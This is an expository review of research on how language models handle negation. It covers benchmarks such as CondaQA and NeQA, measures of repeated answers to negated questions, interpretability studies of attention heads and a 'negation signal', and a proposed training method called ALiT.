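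Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, chose correctly in 46 to 54% of cases without worked examples and 63 to 67% with five, compared with 25% for guessing. The ranges cover two prompts and two methods of answering. In one method, a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four sentences, so the model couldn't reason first. In the other, the model selected a labelled option, and one of the prompts told it which steps to follow. Without examples, 71 to 74% of its mistakes were local negations. Larger models generally did better, so an 8-billion-parameter model shouldn't be taken as representative of the leading systems of 2026.

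Some of these mistakes are also less serious than they look. The model had most trouble with compound sentences, choosing the local negation for 48 to 59% of them, compared with 23 to 33% of sentences with a relative clause such as "who owns the car". For the compound sentence "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the local negation is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". If that is true, the original is false, but the original would also be false if he had attended the meeting without submitting the report, or had done neither. A model that picks the local negation has not overlooked the "not", and it would still answer "no" if asked whether he had done both things. So and colleagues also tested people, who did well on average, though not all of them found these distinctions easy.

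Local negations also give a tester cases where the answer should stay the same. For example, "She stayed inside because it was raining" and "She stayed inside because it was not raining" both imply that she stayed inside.

### Negation in the passage: CondaQA

CondaQA tests whether models can infer what follows from a negated statement, which is harder than reporting what the statement says. In one passage, the physician Galen promotes bloodletting, "then unknown in Rome", and the question is whether doctors in Rome would regularly have performed it. The answer is no, but the passage doesn't state it. A model has to infer it from the fact that doctors can't regularly perform a procedure they don't know about.

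To build the dataset, Ravichander and colleagues searched a July 2021 copy of Wikipedia for passages containing a negation cue. They showed each crowdworker ten passages and let the worker choose one, because some passages, such as one on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, are very hard to edit sensibly. The worker then made three edits. A paraphrase edit expresses the same negation differently, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit reverses the negation, so that what was negated is now true. The worker also changed the rest of the passage where necessary to keep it consistent.

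Next, the worker wrote at least three questions about what the original negation implied and answered each one for all four versions of the passage. Answers could be "yes", "no", "don't know" or a few words from the question or passage, but about 97% were one of the first three.

The sentence about Aisha, in which a crowdworker swapped Sunni and Shia scholars, shows how a cluster works. The original, the paraphrase and the scope edit come from Ravichander and colleagues, but the affirmative edit and the two questions below are invented to complete the example.

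| Version | Sentence | Would Shia scholars trust a report from Aisha? | Do Sunni and Shia scholars disagree about Aisha? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sunni scholars trust narrators such as Aisha, whom Shia reject | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Shia tend to reject narrators such as Aisha, while Sunni scholars tend to trust them | No | Yes |
| Scope | Shia scholars trust narrators such as Aisha, whom Sunni reject | Yes | Yes |
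| Affirmative | Both Sunni and Shia scholars trust narrators such as Aisha | Yes | No |

A model that ignores the edits gets two of four answers right on the first question and three of four on the second. Its accuracy is 62.5%, but its consistency over the four versions is zero.

Thirty-six crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam produced the dataset over about seven months. It has 14,182 question-answer pairs based on 1,289 original passages, with 7,240 pairs in the test set. Five more people answered every development and test question. The team kept a question only if at least four of them agreed, except for some "don't know" questions that the team checked itself. This removed 1,160 pairs from the test set.

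People scored 91.9% on accuracy and 81.6% on consistency. The filter flatters these figures, because if at least four of five people agree on every question, and each person's answer is compared with the others', accuracy can't fall below 80%. Even so, the gap to the models was large:

| Model | Preparation | Reasoned before answering? | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | None | No | 47.8% | 1.4% |
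| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned on CondaQA | No | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | Fine-tuned on CondaQA | No | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-11B | No CondaQA examples | No | 73.1% | 40.0% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | No CondaQA examples | Yes | 67.5% | 31.6% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 8–9 examples in the prompt | No | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 8–9 examples in the prompt | Yes | 66.3% | 27.3% |
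| People | None | n/a | 91.9% | 81.6% |

The best model, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, had been trained on 20 other question-answering datasets before this fine-tuning. Its consistency was 42.18%, about 40 points below the human score.

Ravichander and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA on only the question and the negation cue, without the passage. It scored 56.8% on accuracy and 14.9% on consistency. This was slightly better than RoBERTa, which had the passage and scored 54% on accuracy, so RoBERTa's score is not evidence that it used the passage.

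Comparing the original with one edit at a time shows more clearly what goes wrong. UnifiedQA-v2-3B answered both versions correctly for 72.8% of paraphrases, but only 55.7% of scope edits and 57.2% of reversals. When it got the original right, it also got the scope-edited version right 91% of the time if the answer stayed the same, but 63% of the time if the answer changed. It scored about the same on negation cues missing from its training data (74.4%) as on those it had seen (73.7%).

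Reasoning helped InstructGPT mainly where the edit changed the meaning. Its consistency rose from 36.4% to 45.1% on scope edits and from 34.0% to 44.9% on reversals, but hardly at all on paraphrases (63.9% to 64.3%). This suggests that reasoning helped the model handle negation, not just read the passage.

Without reasoning, InstructGPT got 68.0% of questions right on original passages and 70.6% on paraphrases, but only 53.4% after scope edits and 51.8% after reversals. The model may be answering from what it learned in training, because scope edits and reversals often make the passage false, while paraphrases leave the facts alone. That would be a knowledge conflict and not necessarily a failure to understand negation. Passages about invented people and places would avoid this problem. Ravichander and colleagues suggest instead that such models may work best on passages available online,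 but this seems less likely because the model also did well on the paraphrases, which were new text.

CondaQA scores are available for only some newer models. Tan and Blanco report 58.9% accuracy and 14.8% consistency for Llama-3.2-3B, prompted without worked examples, and 2.1% consistency for the 1-billion-parameter version. These are small models with no special training in reasoning. Gill and colleagues, using separate chats, measured 36.2% consistency for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which is still below the best result of 2022. All three models date from 2024, so we can't tell from these scores how far the leading models of 2026 have closed the gap.

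### Asking the positive and the negated question

A model may answer a negated question wrongly because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact but mishandles the "not". A correct answer can be misleading too. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Pete Townshend set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. If it is asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar there and ignores the "not", it will answer "Townshend". That answer is correct, because it was Jimi Hendrix who burned his guitar, but the model reached it through two mistakes.

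Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, therefore ask both questions, in separate chats, and look for cases where the model answers the positive one correctly and gives the same answer to the negated one. They call this negation blindness and measure it with a BLD score:

BLD = (positive question right and same answer repeated when negated) / (all questions)

Their questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and each comes with a web document containing the answer. A language model wrote most of the negated versions, and three people checked the dataset. They used four formats: yes/no, multiple choice, filling in a blank and free answer. The model that wrote the negated versions, GPT-4o mini, also judged whether each reply meant the same as the original answer. The main results, where the models received no instruction to reason, are as follows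 (lower is better):

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 30.9% | 36.0% | 49.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 67.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7% | 67.1% | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7% | 34.0% | 53.4% | 26.1% |

On multiple choice, all four models got at least 94% of the positive questions right. On the negated questions, three of the four options were correct, so guessing would have scored 75%. All four models scored below that, with Llama at 31%, Mistral at 33%, ChatGPT at 63% and Claude at 65%. These scores are hard to explain unless the models were choosing the original answer again.

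The BLD score divides by all questions, including those where the model got the positive version wrong and so couldn't count as blind. A model can therefore score lower because it answers fewer positive questions correctly. This affects Kim and colleagues' ranking of ChatGPT as the least negation-blind model on yes/no questions, ahead of the more accurate Mistral. The percentages correspond to 356 questions per format. ChatGPT answered the positive version of 270 correctly and gave the same answer when the question was negated for 110 of those, or 41%. Mistral answered 324 correctly and repeated its answer for 113, or 35%, so by this measure it handled negation better. The benchmark by Yoon and colleagues avoids the problem by counting repeated answers only among questions the model originally got right.

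Reasoning generally lowered the BLD score. When Kim and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average across the four formats fell from 40.8% to 29.0%, but ChatGPT's score on yes/no questions rose from 30.9% to 35.4%. They attribute reasoning's failures to errors that carry over from one step to the next. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering by default, still scored 35.1% on free answers, compared with 43.0% for ChatGPT. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 examples of careful reasoning produced a much bigger improvement. Its score on free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4%, while its accuracy on the positive questions dropped by only three points. Results obtained without reasoning may therefore considerably overstate how often a reasoning model would make the same mistake.

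The choice of facts also affects the results. Kim and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each correct answer was. Models repeated well-known answers more often, and Llama's scores for the most and least popular groups differed by about 31 points. A test with only capital cities and famous musicians as answers would probably make negation look harder than one with more obscure answers.

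### Model size and language

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, tested nine open models of 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. They reached a different conclusion from earlier studies, which had found that larger models handled negation no better than small ones. They gave each model a premise and a statement, and asked whether the statement was true. They then repeated the test with the statement's main verb negated. Exactly one of the two statements follows from the premise, so a model that understands both should give opposite answers. The models had to complete "The answer is:" with "True" or "False", so they could not reason before answering.

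Depending on the dataset, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave opposite answers to 38 to 65% of the pairs, and the largest to 70 to 93%. This measures whether the model responded to the negation, not whether it was right, since it could get both answers wrong. Larger models also generally had a smaller gap in accuracy between negated and positive statements. The relationship was strong for statements based on Wikipedia facts but much weaker for statements about everyday scenes. There were exceptions, such as the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, which did worse than the 12-billion one on several datasets.

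Kim and colleagues also found that larger models did better. In the Llama 3.1 family, the BLD score on multiple choice was 37 points lower for the model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion, although the effect varied by format. The two studies use different tasks but agree, so it is fairly likely that size helped the models of 2024, at least when they answered directly.

The evidence on differences between languages is weaker. Vrabcová and colleagues used DeepL to translate their English datasets into Czech, German and Ukrainian. They say in one place that the differences between languages are not significant, but their overall test was significant. Models did worst in Czech. The gap was significant against all three other languages on everyday scenes, but only against English on Wikipedia facts.

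Vrabcová and colleagues expected languages with flexible word order to be harder. Czech fits that expectation, but the models didn't do as badly in Ukrainian, which also has flexible word order. Translation errors might also account for some of the differences. The team checked only 600 rows of each translated dataset. In one Ukrainian sentence, a man who "isn't eating pb and j" became a man who isn't eating ice cream with soy beans. Separating the effects of language and translation would require native speakers to write the sentences, or at least check all of them.

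### How negation tests go wrong

A program that writes the edits can easily produce double negatives by mistake. The tool that Vrabcová and colleagues used turned "There is no one running" into "There isn't no one running", which means that somebody is running in standard English but that nobody is in many dialects. The team replaced it with "There is someone running". They also had to fix a sentence about a person who "has yet to play anyone", because the tool didn't detect "yet" as a negation and added another. Searching for existing negation cues before inserting a new one would catch most such cases. Double negatives that a tester wants to keep should form a separate category, with answers that people have checked.

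Open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" have too many right answers for a fixed answer key. The BLD score therefore counts only repeats of the original answer, but this makes a refusal or an irrelevant reply look like an improvement. The category check by Yoon and colleagues is useful for this reason. People also rarely want to know what isn't the capital of Spain, so a helpful assistant might reasonably take the "not" for a typing error. A question with a purpose, such as which of two medicines a patient should *not* take, would be a fairer test of whether the model noticed the negation.

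Varying the cue automatically can make the wording unnatural. For a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues picked cues at random from a list, which produced "Who hardly smokes the hookah in Alice in Wonderland?" The correct answer is unclear because "hardly" means "very little", not "not at all". Another question asked which newspaper "does never feature" two comic strips. A model may get a question like this wrong because of the question's grammar.

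Negative yes/no questions can be ambiguous because the negation doesn't always reverse the expected answer. "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" and "Is Beijing the capital of China?" both invite the answer "yes". Kim and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", where "{not Beijing}" means "something other than Beijing", although the wording is unnatural.

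*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) shows how much the wording of a negated question matters. It tested 29 models on whether one statement about probability follows from another. For example, if Savir must be at the party, it is probable that Savir will be there. The models ran with reasoning turned off where possible and otherwise at the lowest setting. They averaged 52.3% when the negated question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 33.6% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that".

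The strongest models were among the most affected. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 78.1% to 20.8%, and the share of questions it answered with "yes" rose from 10% to 66%. A score far below 50% on a yes/no test means the model usually gave the opposite of the expected answer. It may have ignored the "not", or it may have read "Is it not correct that…?" as a request for agreement, as many people would, and answered "yes" to mean "yes, it is correct". Either could produce these scores, so test designers should avoid this wording or require the answer as a full sentence.

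A preference for "yes" or "no" can also make a model appear to understand negation. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer "yes" and those with the correct answer "no", and report the lower figure. A model that always says "yes" scores zero, and a coin flip scores 50%. GPT-5.4-mini had an overall accuracy of 65.6%, but its lower figure was 45.5%, and only nine of the 29 models were above 50%. The preference also appeared on questions without negation, so a tester should measure it there before attributing a low score to negation.

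Finally, a negation cue may not affect the answer. Collecting questions by keyword, as some studies of knowledge-graph models do, picks up every "not" regardless of its scope. It can also pick up words that aren't negations. Tan and Blanco point out that "a-" is a negation in "atypical" but not in "attention". The best check is to delete the cue and have people answer the question again. If their answer stays the same, the question belongs among the controls.

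## Why models answer a negated question as if "not" were absent

Researchers first explained the failure by word association. A model trained to predict words learns to associate "robin" with "bird", and putting "not" between them does little to weaken the link. Two 2026 studies of models' internal workings found that models do respond to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer.

### Word association in BERT

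In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" and compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". Both sizes of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every positive sentence and in none of the negated ones. BERT-large's five most likely endings for "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

The nouns came from a 1983 experiment on people, which measured the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that depends on how well the word fits. After "A robin is not a", the response still indicated that "bird" fit better than "tree". So people also associate "robin" with "bird" despite the "not", at least for a moment. But they can then work out that "A robin is not a bird" is false, while BERT's first prediction was also its answer.

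BERT did much better on negated sentences that somebody might say. BERT-large preferred the true ending in all of them, such as one about whether smokers find quitting easy or difficult. It never did so for less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", though the comparison used only 16 items. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences resemble ones in BERT's training text. If so, BERT had learned some common negated phrases without learning what "not" does in general.

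Training on word prediction does little to teach a model how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Only a few words are likely after "A robin is a", so learning them reduces the model's errors. But almost any noun could follow "A robin is not a", so the "not" hardly helps the model predict which one will.

Kassner and Schütze, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), also found that pretrained models were insensitive to negation when filling in blanks in factual statements. In a second edit, called mispriming, they put a wrong answer before the question, and models tended to repeat it. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, saw the same tendency in GPT-type models. When they put "An expectorant is a type of medicine" before "An expectorant isn't a type of", the models became much more likely to give a wrong ending. A word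 can therefore become likely because it has just appeared, as well as because it appeared often in training.

Fine-tuning could correct this if the correct answers in its examples depended on negation, but Hossain and colleagues found that they seldom do. Truong and colleagues, summarizing the same group's work, report that BERT-type models scored lower on examples with negation even after fine-tuning on the relevant task.

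### Why larger models sometimes did worse

If a model ignores "not", knowing more facts makes it worse at negated questions. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Beyond Positive Scaling* using NeQA, a set of 1,718 two-option negated questions. One question is "Child does not want?", with the options "love" and "marriage". The correct answer is "marriage", because "love" was the answer to the original question about what a child wants. Many of the questions are this clumsy, but crowdworkers who checked 50 of them agreed with the answer key every time.

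Zhang and colleagues split the task into answering the positive question and understanding the negation. Let *q* be the chance that the model would choose the right option for the positive question, and *n* the chance that it applies the negation by switching to the other option. There are two ways to get the negated question right:

- The model has the right positive answer and switches. If the two are independent, this has probability *qn*.
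- The model has the wrong positive answer and doesn't switch. This has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *n*).

Adding them gives

accuracy = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n)

Suppose that *n* is 0.2, so the model usually ignores the negation. If *q* is 0.6, accuracy is 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. Raising *q* to 0.9 lowers accuracy to 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If *n* is 0.9, the same gain in knowledge raises accuracy from 0.58 to 0.82. Rearranging the formula as (1 − n) + q(2n − 1) shows that more knowledge lowers accuracy when *n* is below one half and raises it when *n* is above one half.

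This can explain why accuracy on negated questions sometimes falls and then recovers as models improve. Knowledge rises fairly steadily with size, while the ability to apply a negation stays low for a while and then rises quickly. The results for one series of OpenAI models, which answered directly without worked examples, have this shape. The last column is calculated from the other two with the formula:

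| Model | Positive questions right | Negated questions right | Implied *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 47% | 53% | Too close to guessing to tell |
| text-curie-001 | 51% | 48% | Too close to guessing to tell |
| text-davinci-001 | 88% | 31% | 0.25 |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 56% | 0.57 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 71% | 0.73 |

The last two models are later versions that were trained differently, so size may not explain the recovery. Zhang and colleagues also used only 100 questions, drawn from groups where larger models clearly did better on the positive versions. That selection makes the pattern easier to see, but the results give little evidence of how common it is.

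Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the second skill directly by asking whether "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" are the same or different. The two later models got 95% and 99% of these questions right. Rescaling these scores so that guessing counts as zero gives *n* = 0.90 and 0.98. The formula then predicts 85% and 93% on the negated questions, well above the actual 56% and 71%. Evidently a model can recognise that two sentences differ and still not use the difference when it answers. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the split to explain the direction of the trend, not to predict exact scores.

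Giving text-davinci-001 solved examples without reasoning lowered its accuracy on NeQA to 9%, but examples with reasoning raised it to 89%. The reasoning consisted of answering the positive question and then picking the other option, so the examples showed the model how to answer NeQA questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on text with a controlled amount of negation. They took sentences expressing an opinion and added a statement to each, either "This does suggest it is good" (or "bad") or the same statement with "not" after "does". When 0.01% of the added statements were negated, larger models did worse on negated statements after one pass through the data. At 0.1%, performance first fell and then rose as models got larger, and at 1%, larger models did better. More passes through the data had a similar effect to more negation. The researchers think this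 happens because training reduces the most common errors before rare ones.

The experiment used a single sentence pattern, though, and 1% was enough. Ordinary English surely contains negation in more than 1% of sentences, so the rarity of "not" can't be the whole explanation. Text in which "not" makes a particular next word predictable may be rare, as Ettinger suggested.

Training models to follow instructions helped on some tests and not on others. Truong and colleagues compared text-davinci-001, which they treat as plain GPT-3, with text-davinci-003. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with "not" added to one or both, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.7%. But the newer model was slightly worse at completing statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". It gave 19.5% of the probability for its top guesses to words on a list of wrong endings, compared with 17.2% for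 the older model and 8.3% for GPT-J, which has only 6 billion parameters.

The comparison doesn't isolate instruction training, because Zhang and colleagues list text-davinci-001 as already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Truong and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that Google's Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model trained on instructions, beat GPT-3 on most of the sentence-pair tests, but in their full results it did so on only two of five. Their finding that ChatGPT handled difficult examples well comes from a small trial. Vrabcová and Kim's teams measured improvement with size in models from 2024, which would fit a higher *n*, where extra knowledge helps.

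### Late attention layers can override the negation

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied six open base models (pretrained but not trained as assistants) with about 7 billion parameters each. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "indeed" instead of "not". For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog".

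The models chose the right word for 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would get 50%. Yet in 95 to 98% of the pairs, the negated prompt moved the gap between the two words' scores in the right direction, as in the invented brush example, where "hair brush" lost a point and still came first. Some of the movement may come from removing "indeed", which could favour "frog". Prompts with neither "indeed" nor a negation would have been a useful control.

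To find out why the model still favored "frog", Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the network. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result. The model forms its prediction of the next word at the last position in the prompt.

Their method, Attention Sink, restricts the heads from a chosen layer onwards so that they can draw only on the current position and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. These layers can still process information that has already arrived, but they can't fetch anything more from "amphibian". The heads already put 64 to 80% of their attention on these two positions, so the restriction probably disrupts the network less than deleting the heads would.

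| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Negated prompts right with late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in every model, though the gains are somewhat overstated because the team used the same prompts to choose the best layer for each model. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Even so, losing access to information should make a network better at negation only if that information had been supporting the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible for this "shortcut heads".

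In Llama-3.1, the helpful and harmful heads are only a few layers apart. Restricting attention around layer 14 of 32 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Restricting it around layer 17 raised accuracy, and restricting it in much later layers had little effect.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell, then rose and levelled off. The scores moved in the right direction from early on. The NeQA formula predicts the initial fall if a model learns associations faster than it learns to apply "not" strongly enough.

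The team then considered two ways the helpful part might work. In suppression, the model starts with animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the whole phrase, which raises the scores of suitable answers such as mammals. They found signs of both in Llama-3.1 and Mistral.

Information about "not" reaches the position of the negated phrase within the first few layers. Attention heads in the middle layers then carry information from there to the last position. To interpret what the heads carry, Zhou and colleagues converted their output into scores for words. "Solid" scored highly for "not gas", and "inland" did for "not located near the ocean". They had another language model search the ten highest-scoring words in each of nine layers for words related to the negated phrase. It found at least one for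 over 80% of prompts. For over 30% of prompts, words related to the concept being negated were among the lowest-scoring.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role. The two percentages are weak evidence, because far more words count as related to "not gas" than to "gas", and the annotator had 90 words per prompt to choose from. In one case, it could count "remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". The more convincing evidence is that the related words were most common around layer 14, where restricting attention did the most damage.

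### How often current models repeat the original answer

Yoon and colleagues tested eight newer models on complete questions from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over documents about invented people, and GQA and PTR ask about images. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions such as "What is by no means the capital of India?"

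GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the wording and rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which can add a claim about time. That left 105,048 pairs, with up to four versions of the same question. The team used about half of them for the main test.

The models answered the positive and negated questions separately. The repeat rates below cover only questions whose positive version the model answered correctly. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so the last column compares all eight models on the four text benchmarks:

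| Model | Positive questions right | Repeated the answer, all benchmarks taken | Repeated the answer, text benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 45.2% |
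| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 43.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than the open models, but they weren't clearly better at negation. Gemma 3 27B repeated its original answer to the negated question less often than either. When models changed their answer, the new one was the right type, such as another city, in 87 to 98% of cases.

Memorized associations can't account for all the repeated answers. On PhantomWiki, where the people are invented and the answers come from the documents, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 33% of the time. Models can apparently also repeat an answer they have only just worked out.

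The rates are hard to apply to everyday use because Yoon and colleagues don't report what instructions they gave the models or whether the models could reason before answering. Reasoning generally reduced repeats in Kim's study and made a very large difference on NeQA, so a model that reasons first might do much better. The team also didn't have people answer the questions, so it is unclear how many people would also say "Madrid".

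GPT-5.6 Luna also graded all the answers, including its own. This probably matters less, because three of the researchers checked a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repeat matched Luna's 98% of the time. However, they didn't check whether Luna grades its own answers differently.

Models were generally more likely to repeat an answer when they had originally given it a higher probability, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. This breaks the assumption in the NeQA formula that knowledge and negation are independent. If *n* is lowest for the questions a model knows best, the model's accuracy will be lower than the average values of *q* and *n* predict.

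The other was a preference for particular replacement answers. If a model tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that is not some country's capital, it will usually be right for Spain and wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues found that in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when their preferred replacement was also the original answer than when it wasn't.

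### Tracing "not" through Gemma

Yoon and colleagues used activation patching to study how a model answers a negated question successfully. They ran the model on the positive and negated versions of a question, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer scores changed. For example, if "not" changed the gap between the scores for "Madrid" and "Paris" by ten points and the copied value reversed two of those points, the effect would be 20%. Most of these experiments used Gemma 3 12B, on questions where the model had changed its answer appropriately.

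The effect of "not" reached the last position of the question indirectly. Blocking the direct path had an effect of only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had an effect of 15.1%, mostly in layers 8 to 11. Paths from those words to the last position mattered most in layers 22 to 25, with an effect of 21.9%.

"Not" changed the network's internal values at the last position in a similar way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues averaged this change over many questions and called it the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, Gemma returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6% without the subtraction.

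The result was much weaker in other models. At the layer tested most closely in each, subtracting the signal raised the figure from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 and had no effect in Llama 3.1 (19.6% and 19.7%). Subtracting it at earlier layers had more effect in Llama, so the choice of layer partly explains the difference. Still, the evidence that a single signal accounts for much of the effect so far comes mainly from Gemma.

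The signal had three effects in the layers after it:

- **Less retrieval of the original answer.** Some attention heads drew less on words such as "Spain", which lead to "Madrid".
- **More support for the right kind of answer.** Other heads drew more on "the capital of" and favoured cities in general.
- **Support for a particular replacement.** A small group of MLP neurons, the individual units of those networks, favoured one candidate, such as "Paris".

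Resetting five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values for the positive question reversed 35.2% of the effect of "not". Resetting the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons reversed almost none of it. The selected heads and neurons matter, but most of the effect must come from other parts of the model.

The third role is also less clear than the description suggests, because a stronger response mainly suppressed the original answer rather than promoting the replacement. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes in the 256 neurons, the original answer, "Madrid", became much less likely. The replacement, "Paris", also became less likely, but by a smaller amount.

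In failed cases, the same changes occurred but were smaller. The share of one head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from its normal 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer. Strengthening the changes in 606 failed cases made Gemma drop the original answer in 42.4% of them, and nearly all of this effect came from the neurons. Removing what the selected heads drew from words such as "Spain" alone made it do so in only 5.1%.

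Yoon and colleagues suggest that the correction fails when it is too weak to override a strongly supported answer. They tested whether these heads gave the original answer more support in the failed cases and found no sign of it in any of four models; in Gemma 3 4B, the support was lower. Confidence is associated with repeating the original answer, but stronger retrieval through these heads doesn't seem to be the reason.

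### Where the two accounts differ

The two 2026 studies mostly agree on how the effect of "not" moves through the model. In both, "not" first affects the words it applies to, and attention in the middle layers then carries the effect to the last position. Zhou and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Yoon and colleagues tested the version trained to follow instructions. The most important layers were around 14 in the first study and 13 in the second. Both studies also found that a model that gives the same answer when the question is negated has usually still responded to the negation.

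Researchers disagree about why a model's response to "not" isn't enough to change its answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a competing process, in which late attention heads promote the original answer again. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the negation process itself, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude. The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. An attention head that still draws on "Spain" after a negation could be called a shortcut head or one that "not" failed to suppress.

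Neither intervention fixed most of the failures. Zhou and colleagues restricted late attention in six models, which removed 18% to 38% of the errors on negated prompts. Yoon and colleagues strengthened the response in four models, which then dropped their original answers in 33% to 46% of failed cases. Applying both interventions to the same model and questions would show whether they repair the same failures.

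The teams also describe the replacement answer differently. Zhou and colleagues say it depends on what the question excludes, as when "not gas" leads to "solid". Yoon and colleagues say it is mostly a default answer that the model gives whatever the question excludes. The prompts could explain this difference. "Not gas" leaves only a few alternatives, and "solid" is an obvious one, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, and nothing in the question makes one more likely than another.

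Zhou and colleagues don't explain why a third of prompts fail even without the late attention. Their prompts are also all short, with an explicit "not" or similar word before a category. Yoon and colleagues don't explain why confident answers are harder to overturn. They say that people, unlike their models, use the original answer to work out what to exclude, but they base this on earlier psychology experiments rather than on people answering the same questions. Both teams could examine the internals of open models only, so the cause of the repeats in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna remains a guess. It is also unclear whether either explanation applies to negation in a passage, as in CondaQA, or to a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

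### Training a stronger response to "not"

If a model already responds in the right direction, training can try to amplify the response. Yoon and colleagues propose a method for this called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It starts from the model's raw scores for the first word, or part of a word, of the answer. It takes the difference that "not" makes to these scores and multiplies it by a number β, which is at least 1:

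target scores = positive scores + β × (negated scores − positive scores)

The method uses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original one by a set margin. That margin is the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the positive question, so an answer the model gives with more confidence needs a bigger correction.

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 8 and "Paris" scores 5 on the positive question, a lead of 3 for "Madrid". On the negated question they score 6 and 5.5, so the model still answers "Madrid". The "not" has lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 0.5. Multiplying these changes by β = 2.4 puts "Madrid" at 3.2 and "Paris" at 6.2, which gives "Paris" the required lead of 3. If "Madrid" had started at 10 and "not" had caused the same changes, the required lead would be 5 and β would have to be 4.

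ALiT then trains the model to give probabilities that match the target scores on negated questions. A second part of the training objective penalizes changes to the model's answers on positive questions. If "not" makes no useful difference to the scores, the method has nothing to amplify and leaves the target unchanged.

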